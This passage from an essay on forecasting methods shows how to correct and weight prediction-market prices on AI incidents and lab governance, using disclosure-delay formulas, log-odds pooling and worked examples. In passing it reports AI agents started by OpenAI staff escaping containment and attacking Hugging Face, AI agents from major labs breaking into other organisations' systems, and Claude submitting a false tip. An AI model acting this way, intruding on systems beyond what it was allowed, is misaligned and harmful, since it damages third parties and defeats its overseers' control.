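If the share *s* is 73%, the implied chance for the three-month contract reaches 100%. Nobody knows the true value of *s*, and a longer contract doesn't help to find it, because the extra time only catches incidents that were going to come out anyway. For a short contract, the guess about *s* can affect the implied chance more than anything the traders know.

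A large *s* isn't appropriate for every kind of incident. Hugging Face noticed its own break-in, and an accident that shut down a hospital would be hard to hide. Most of the missing cases are likely to be quiet break-ins and thefts.

### Contracts on real incidents

Few contracts cover AI incidents, and most are tiny. The largest example here is a real-money contract on whether ChatGPT would have an outage by 28 February 2026, which drew $99,000 from 365 traders, according to Struct. Kalshi doesn't appear to have a comparable contract.

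That contract needed almost no correction for delay. It paid YES if OpenAI's status page classed an incident affecting ChatGPT as a "Partial/Full Outage" once the incident was over. If confirming an outage typically takes half a day, about 98% of those in a four-week window would be confirmed in time. A later version, whose rules Struct also reproduces, stays open if an outage is continuing at the deadline and uses the first classification after it ends. Both versions depend on OpenAI's own classification, so one employee's choice of label could decide the result.

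Questions about more serious incidents have attracted much less interest. All four below run to the end of 2026, so it is too early to score them.

| Question | Estimate | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Will a major laboratory announce a theft of model weights? (Manifold) | 41% in May | 36 |
| Will loss of control of an AI system cause over $100 million in damage? (Manifold) | 25% in May | 26 |
| Will an AI agent seriously damage a major company? (Manifold) | 21% in April | 7 |
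| Will anyone confirm that the agents in the Hugging Face attack took OpenAI's weights? (Metaculus) | 7% in September | 14 |

Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* is close to the theft contract used as an example throughout earlier sections. For a YES resolution, Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic has to disclose a cyberattack that happened after the market opened and say it believes someone stole the weights of a proprietary model. A theft from xAI wouldn't count, and neither would one that happened before the market opened, even if it was disclosed in time.

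The contract's price was 41%. Dividing that by 40%, the earlier guess at the share of thefts that are noticed and announced in time, gives more than 100%. Allowing for several thefts gives a 73% chance of at least one. A reader who finds that too high has reason to doubt the price, which moved almost four points when a trading bot bet 78 mana on NO. After checking the criteria, the bot estimated 18%.

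The wording of Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* causes more trouble. An AI system wrote the description. It has a broad criterion, that a system operates "in ways not intended by its developers", but also requires damage that is "quantifiable and directly attributable". The attack on Hugging Face clearly meets the first criterion, but whether it meets the second depends on someone adding up the cost. The rules also require a documented incident in 2026 but leave unclear whether the documents can appear in 2027.

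That contract names official incident databases among its sources, but a database may not establish when an incident happened. The OECD entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the attack, almost two weeks after it began. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated", and the OECD warns readers not to treat the contents of its incident monitor as its official views.

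Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* has a better standard of evidence. The facts must be established by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that they are more likely true than not, so no confession is needed. But the company must have been worth over $10 billion, and its own staff must have started the agent that damaged it. In the year's most famous AI incident, agents started by OpenAI's staff attacked Hugging Face, so the damage to Hugging Face wouldn't count and the contract could still resolve NO.

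Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* concerns an event that either had or hadn't happened by the time anyone forecast it, so the arithmetic is simpler. On 9 September, 3.7 months remained. Assuming a mean delay of three months, a theft that had happened and would eventually come out had a 71% chance of coming out by the deadline. The 7% forecast then implies about a 10% chance of a theft.

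If half of such thefts never come out, the implied chance is about 28%. The calculation has to allow for the two months of silence since the attack, which make it more likely that any theft would be one that stays secret. The lower figure seems more reasonable. By September, OpenAI and two outside organisations had published long reports on the attack, and the outside organisations had received about 1,300 agent transcripts. They could still have missed a theft of weights, but they had looked much harder than usual.

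### A question that can be settled

The following question is an attempt to avoid these problems.

*Will an AI agent run by Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI break into another organisation's computer systems between 1 January and 30 June 2027 and cause at least $1 million in losses, as confirmed by 31 December 2027?*

- The break-in starts with the first unauthorised access, which must fall between 1 January and 30 June 2027, in Coordinated Universal Time. If a confirming body gives only a month, that is enough.
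- An agent counts if the company's staff ran it, or if a contractor or government body ran it while testing the company's model. Customers' agents don't count.
- By the end of 31 December 2027, one of the following must state publicly that the break-in happened and whose agent was responsible: the company, the affected organisation, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency or the UK National Cyber Security Centre. A news report based on unnamed sources isn't enough.
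- Losses include the cost of investigation and repair, added up across all organisations affected by the same break-in. A confirming body's published figure settles the amount. If there is no figure, the panel decides whether the losses more likely than not reached $1 million.
- Three panel members, named before trading opens, settle any dispute by majority vote within 30 days and publish their reasons. They may use only evidence that was public by the deadline. They can't trade on the question or work for any of the four companies.
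- If a confirmed break-in meets every other condition but the panel can't tell whether it started inside the window, the exchange cancels the contract and undoes all trades, unless another break-in clearly qualifies. It also cancels if fewer than two panel members can serve on a dispute. If nobody confirms a break-in, the contract pays NO.

The six months between the two dates do most of the work. If *G* is the extra time allowed for disclosure, the chance of confirmation becomes

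1 − (*L* ÷ *T*) × e^(−*G*/*L*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/*L*))

If the incident window *T* and the extra time for disclosure *G* are both six months, and the mean delay is three months, an expected 94% of incidents in the window would be disclosed in time, compared with 57% if disclosure also had to come by 30 June. On the 2026 calendar, Anthropic's January and April cases and Google's May case would all have met the date requirements and the confirmation rule, but none would have done so with a single deadline of 30 June.

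At 4% a year, a NO buyer would lose about 1.8 cents of interest on a 90-cent share over the extra six months, so an exchange listing this question should pay interest on positions.

The loss threshold keeps out cases like the Philadelphia tip. The website's records marked the tip as spam, and it was never passed on to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). But the threshold is also the part of the contract the panel is most likely to have to rule on, since a company can admit a break-in within weeks and never publish what it cost. A lower threshold would give the panel fewer borderline cases, but it would also count incidents that few readers care about.

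The cancellation rule is deliberately narrow. If the exchange cancelled contracts whenever evidence was thin, a laboratory could avoid a YES resolution by disclosing nothing useful. Paying 50 cents a share in doubtful cases would be worse, because traders would buy cheap YES shares in the hope that the outcome would be unclear.

However it is worded, a contract can't pay out on a break-in that nobody reports. At a price of 10 cents, this contract would imply about an 11% chance of a qualifying incident if all such incidents eventually became public, and 15% if 30% of them never did.

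## How much weight to give a market price

After correcting a market price for contract wording, disclosure and known bias, a forecaster still has to combine it with other evidence. A simple method is to make an estimate without looking at the price, convert the estimate and the corrected price to log-odds, and take a weighted average of the two.

### Log-odds pooling

The log-odds, or logit, of a probability *p* is ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]. It is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. If *w* is the weight on the price, from 0 to 1, the combined probability *P* satisfies

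logit(*P*) = (1 − *w*) × logit(own estimate) + *w* × logit(corrected price)

Suppose the forecaster's own estimate is 30% and the corrected price is 10%. Their logits are −0.85 and −2.20. With *w* = 0.4, the weighted average is −1.39, which converts to a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.39) = 20%. With *w* = 0.8, the probability is 13%.

An ordinary weighted average would give 22% and 14%, so the choice of method makes little difference here. It matters more when one probability is very small. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), pooling 0.1% and 50% with equal weights gives about 3%, while an ordinary average gives 25%.

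Log-odds pooling is sensitive to differences between tiny prices. If your own estimate is 30% and you give the market equal weight, a price of 1 cent produces a pooled estimate of 6%, and a price of 0.1 cents produces 2%. But when a contract has a year to run, traders have almost no reason to correct an error of one cent, so it is safer to treat any price below 1 cent on such a contract as 1 cent.

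The right way to combine two probabilities depends on whether they rest on the same evidence. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that equal-weight log-odds pooling is exactly right when they do, and too cautious when they rest on independent evidence. For example, suppose everyone initially gives an event a 5% chance. An interview with an employee raises a forecaster's estimate to 20%, and unrelated evidence raises the market price to 20 cents. Together, the two pieces of evidence justify 54%, but equal-weight log-odds pooling gives 20%.

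Forecasters and traders mostly read the same news about AI laboratories, so log-odds pooling is a reasonable default. One exception is doubt about what the rules mean. If a contract has a 90% chance of paying when a closed beta counts as a release and a 20% chance when it doesn't, and both readings are equally likely, its overall chance of paying is the ordinary average, 55%.

Some forecasters also "extremise" a pooled forecast, which means multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, multiply by about 1.73 to correct an AI system whose forecasts stay too close to 50%. This is the recalibration formula with a slope of 1.73 and a zero intercept. Someone who has already recalibrated the price shouldn't also extremise the combined estimate, since that would turn the 13% above into 3%.

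### How markets compare with other forecasts

In a 2017 experiment by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events, some by trading and others by stating probabilities. Prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But teams' stated probabilities were more accurate than prices once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and good forecasters, and moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The teams' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. In a 2019 study by Jason Dana and colleagues, traders stated a probability before each trade. The pooled probabilities were at least as accurate as the prices, and combining the two was more accurate than using prices alone.

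Those experiments used recruited participants, and today's exchanges have professional traders and far more money. This table gives Brier scores from more recent comparisons. The questions differ from row to row, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Questions | Market | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 57 questions, forecast in July 2024 | 0.100 | Superforecasters: 0.083 |
| 322 contracts at five dates each, spring 2025 | 0.111 | AI system with search: 0.126 |
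| 64 contracts, August 2025 | 0.111 | The same AI system: 0.100 |
| 144 contracts, September 2026 | 0.176 | Best of four AI models: 0.217 |

The first row comes from *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), which analyzes ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The superforecasters had seen a market price from ten days before their forecasts were due, so they were improving on a price as well as competing with one. Their lead of 0.017, from a single round, has a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.035.

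The middle rows come from Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater. Their spring 2025 contracts covered politics, economics and technology, including AI, and each had at least 5,000 shares traded. The lead in the August test could easily be luck. Without search, the same system scored 0.361 in that test, worse than answering 50% every time, which shows how much an AI forecaster depends on search.

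The last row comes from *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), which gave every model the same search results. On standard sports bets, the models came within 0.004 of the market, and almost all of the gap came from other subjects. The models more often lacked a public fact than misread one. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales. The market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%, and the album sold 61,000.

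Traders probably have less of this advantage when the missing fact is a laboratory's secret, because most of them don't know it either. The test also favoured markets because its contracts closed within two weeks and Tao and colleagues left out any with vague rules. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on disputed AI contracts.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that an AI system had ranked above superforecasters on market questions for the first time, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation.

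Someone who has a market price needs to know whether another forecast adds anything to it. Dominus found that 442 of 527 sets of ForecastBench forecasts were significantly less accurate than the market price the benchmark supplied. None was reliably more accurate after correcting for the number of tests, though the superforecasters and the top AI system came closest.

Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, measured how much each forecast improved a prediction based on the price. Adding a typical AI model's forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1% in relative terms, while adding a superforecaster's raised it by about 9%. The superforecaster figure comes from one round. The AI figure mostly describes general models that the benchmark ran in a standard way, and systems built for research did slightly better.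 Vaticinus itself develops forecasting systems.

### Choosing the weight from past scores

To choose *w* from experience, a forecaster needs resolved questions for which they recorded both their own estimate and the price on the same day. Three numbers matter: the Brier score of the estimates, the Brier score of the prices, and *D*, the average squared difference between the two. For an ordinary weighted average, the combined Brier score is exactly

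(1 − *w*) × own score + *w* × market score − *w*(1 − *w*) × *D*

The last term is the benefit of combining forecasts whose errors partly cancel. The score is best when

*w* = 0.5 + (own score − market score) ÷ (2 × *D*)

The best weight for log-odds pooling will be slightly different, but this is a good starting point.

Alur and colleagues fitted such weights on their 322 contracts. The market's weight was 0.67 and the AI system's was 0.33. The combined forecast scored 0.106, better than either alone. Their results imply that *D* was about 0.045, three times the gap between the two scores, so the less accurate forecast was still useful.

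Tao and colleagues averaged the forecasts of their four AI models, and the average scored 0.219. They then combined it with the market price. Even with 80% of the weight on the market, the combination scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market's 0.176. *D* was only about 0.034, less than the 0.043 gap between the models' score and the market's. The formula gives the market a weight above 1, so the forecaster should use the price alone.

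A personal record is usually too short for this calculation. Suppose someone has 40 resolved questions, with a score of 0.19 for their own estimates, 0.17 for the prices and a *D* of 0.04. The formula gives *w* = 0.75, but the standard error is about 0.33, so the best weight could easily be 0.4 or 1. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take more than 400 independent questions. Vaticinus found the same problem with a similar statistic, which ranked forecasters very differently on two random halves of the questions.

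With 40 questions, it is reasonable to start from a default weight and move about a quarter of the way towards the calculated weight. A default of 0.6 would become 0.64.

Someone with no comparable record has to use judgement. Statistical methods for setting weights without scores give different answers. *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2015) applies three of them to the same set of opinions, and the results range from equal weights to ignoring some opinions entirely.

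It helps to check first whether the weight matters. If the two numbers are 12% and 10%, any weight gives nearly the same answer. If they are 30% and 10%, weights from 0.2 to 0.8 give answers from 25% to 13%. A difference that large is also a reason to reread the contract, because the two numbers may be for different events.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The formula assumes the price hasn't already influenced the forecaster's own estimate. If it has, the price gets more weight than the forecaster intends. If forecasters move their estimate a fraction *v* of the way towards the price, in log-odds, and then pool the result with the price at weight *w*, the price's total weight is 1 − (1 − *v*)(1 − *w*).

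Suppose a forecaster would have said 30%, but sees a price of 10 cents and settles on 18%, which is halfway in log-odds. Pooling that 18% with the price at *w* = 0.6 gives the price a total weight of 0.8, so the result is 13% instead of the intended 16%. The simplest way to avoid counting the price twice is to write down an estimate before looking at any market.

Fitted weights can mislead for the same reason. On another set of 76 questions, Alur and colleagues' method gave their AI system a weight of 0.87 and the market 0.14. But the system scored 0.075 on those questions, the same as a version that had seen the market price. The version that hadn't seen it scored 0.085. So the market probably got a low weight because the AI forecast already included its price.

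Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of ForecastBench forecasts correlated above 0.95 with market prices. That doesn't prove copying, since good forecasters should often agree with a good market, but an AI forecast that closely follows the price shouldn't count as a second opinion. Anyone asking an AI system for an independent estimate should block its access to prediction markets and to news articles that quote them.

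People on one platform can also copy the price on another. Suppose Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus all show 10%, and the forecaster's own estimate is 30%. Averaging the log odds of all four numbers with equal weight gives 13%. If Manifold's traders and Metaculus's forecasters looked up Polymarket's price, there is only one outside source, and weighting it equally with the forecaster's own estimate gives 18%.

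Price histories can help show whether platforms are independent sources. If prices on two platforms repeatedly move a few hours after the price on a third, with no news in between, it is best to treat all three as one source. If all three prices move within minutes of an announcement, traders on each platform may have reacted separately, but they still relied on the same evidence.

### The cost of too much suspicion

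A forecaster who knows about insiders, rigged votes and manipulated prices may want to ignore markets altogether. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) tested how suspicion affects people who use prices to make decisions in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*.

In each of the 196 laboratory markets, eight students traded contracts on which of three states was true. Each trader knew one state that was false, and together they knew enough to identify the true one. Four other students, the "managers", watched the prices and voted on a policy. The right policy earned each manager 400 points, a wrong one lost them 400, and a safe option earned them 100. Following the market was therefore better on average than the safe option if the market was right more than 62.5% of the time.

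In some markets, two of the traders would earn 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half the sessions, the experimenters announced whether such manipulators were present. In the other half, managers knew only that there was a 50% chance.

When there were no manipulators, the highest price identified the true state 93% of the time if everyone knew there were none, and 95% of the time if they didn't. Suspicion didn't make the prices less useful, but the share of managers' votes that followed the highest price fell from 89.3% to 75.6%. The suspicious managers' votes earned an average of 237 points, 63% of the 374 they would have earned by always following the highest price.

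Real manipulators made prices less accurate. When managers weren't told about them, the option with the highest price was the right one in only 68% of markets. Managers would still have earned more by following the highest price than by taking the safe option, but they actually earned less than the safe option paid, partly because many voted against the market.

The traders in this experiment always collectively had all the information needed to find the answer, which often isn't true of traders betting on questions about an AI laboratory. So the result is a reason not to overreact to possible manipulation, but it doesn't justify trusting a price when no trader has useful information.

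A forecaster can allow for manipulation without discarding the price. Suppose a price is 14 cents, and there is a 50% chance that someone pushed it up from 10. The forecaster can then use the average of the two, 12 cents. If their own estimate is 30% and they give the market a weight of 0.6, this lowers their final estimate from 19% to 18%. Ignoring the market would raise it to 30%.

### Suggested weights for AI questions

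The weights below are judgements, not measurements. They apply when the market is active, its rules are fairly clear, and the forecaster has studied the question and already corrected the price.

| Question | Weight on the price | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will a laboratory release a model within a few weeks? | 0.8 | The result is public, many people know the plans, and traders are paid soon. |
| Will a chief executive leave within a few months? | 0.6 | The result is usually clear, but the few people who know about a dismissal beforehand rarely seem to trade on it. |
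| Why did a board dismiss its chief executive? | 0.2 | The price largely predicts how one person will choose between overlapping answers. |
| Will an incident happen, judging from a contract on its confirmation? | 0.4 | Confirmation is public, but the markets are small and the disclosure correction rests on guesses. |
| Will AI cause a catastrophe decades from now? | 0.1 | Traders would wait decades for their money, and might not be alive to collect it. |

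Halving these weights seems reasonable for a market with only a handful of traders. A forecaster who knows little about the laboratory should raise them, because their own estimate is then a poor alternative to the price.

A forecaster's own research probably adds most when the price is near 50 cents. Dominus found that ForecastBench forecasters did best relative to the market on questions priced in that range. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), a study of contracts on which words executives will say on earnings calls, also found AI forecasts particularly helpful when the market was uncertain.

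### A governance question, from price to estimate

The prices in this example and the next are invented. In early December, a contract trades at 10 cents. It resolves YES if a laboratory's chief executive leaves the job for any reason by 30 June. The forecaster wants to know the chance that the board will force the chief executive out.

1. *Bias and waiting.* Contracts about a single person tend to overprice YES. With nearly seven months to run and 4% interest, a price of 10 cents is also consistent with any chance from 8% to 10.2%. These two effects overlap, so the forecaster makes one correction, to 8%.
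2. *Wording.* The chief executive might leave voluntarily or fall ill. The forecaster puts the chance of YES without a forced departure at 3%, and assumes that a forced departure always counts. The chance of a forced departure is then (0.08 − 0.03) ÷ (1 − 0.03), or 5.2%.
3. *Own estimate.* Before looking at the price, the forecaster wrote down 12%, based on the board's past disputes.
4. *Pooling.* With *w* = 0.6, the combined estimate is 7%.

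The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of YES without a forced departure | 5% (if 5%) | 9% (if 1%) |
| Price after the bias correction | 6% (if 7 cents) | 9% (if 10 cents) |
| Own estimate | 5% (if 6%) | 9% (if 20%) |
| Weight on the price | 6% (if 0.8) | 9% (if 0.4) |

None of the four assumptions affects the answer much more than the others. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the answer could be as low as 3% or as high as 15%. A fair summary would be "about 7%, and probably between 5% and 9%", with the wider range alongside.

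### An incident question, from price to estimate

At the start of January, YES costs 6 cents on a contract that resolves YES if a named laboratory confirms by 31 March that one of its AI agents broke into another organisation's systems during those three months. A forecaster wants to estimate the probability of such a break-in, whether or not the laboratory confirms it.

Low-priced contracts tend to be overpriced, so the forecaster adjusts the price down to 5 cents. If disclosure takes three months on average, 37% of the incidents that eventually become public would do so in time. If 30% of incidents never become public, the chance that any given incident is confirmed in time is 0.70 × 0.37, or 26%. If more than one incident is possible, the 5-cent price implies an 18% chance of at least one break-in.

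The forecaster bases an independent estimate on the 2026 cases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had 12 company-quarters between them from January to September, and five of those (42%) had a known break-in. The forecaster lowers this to 30%, assuming that laboratories have since made their tests safer. Pooling 30% and 18% with *w* = 0.4 gives 25%.

| Assumption | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
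|---|---|---|
| Mean disclosure delay | 20% (if 1 month) | 30% (if 6 months) |
| Share of incidents never disclosed | 22% (if none) | 30% (if 60%) |
| Own estimate | 16% (if 15%) | 33% (if 45%) |
| Weight on the price | 22% (if 0.6) | 27% (if 0.2) |

If all of these were wrong in the same direction, the answer could range from about 10% to 45%. The forecaster's own estimate matters most.

The forecaster's 30% and the market's 18% are also closer than they look. If a break-in would have a 26% chance of being confirmed, a 30% chance of a break-in would justify a price of about 8 cents, only 3 cents from the corrected price.

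### What to report when citing a price

A paper that cites a market price should give readers enough information to repeat the calculation:

- The platform, the exact question, and the date and time of the price. Across 3,175 ForecastBench questions, prices had a Brier score of 0.077 on the day forecasts were due, against 0.084 for prices ten days older. In a fast-moving case like Altman's dismissal, even the hour matters.
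- The full rules, including any clarifications, saved as they stood that day and not just linked.
- The total volume and the number of traders, along with the best current offers to buy and sell. A last trade at 10 cents means little if the best offers are 4 and 18 cents.
- The raw price and each correction, with the reason for it and the numbers assumed.
- The author's own estimate, whether they made it before seeing the price, the weight and the resulting range.

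For the incident example, a suitable note might read:

> At 15:00 UTC on 4 January 2027, YES traded at 6 cents, with offers at 5 and 7. By then 31 traders had exchanged $4,200. The contract pays only if the laboratory confirms a break-in by 31 March (rules in the appendix). We lowered the price to 5 cents for bias and assumed a 26% chance that the laboratory would confirm a break-in by then if one had happened, which implies an 18% chance of a break-in. Our own estimate, written before we saw the price, was 30%. We pooled the two, giving the price a weight of 0.4. The result is 25%, with a range of 10% to 45%.

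An author who makes several such forecasts should also publish the ones that turn out badly. Otherwise nobody can use the record to choose a better weight.
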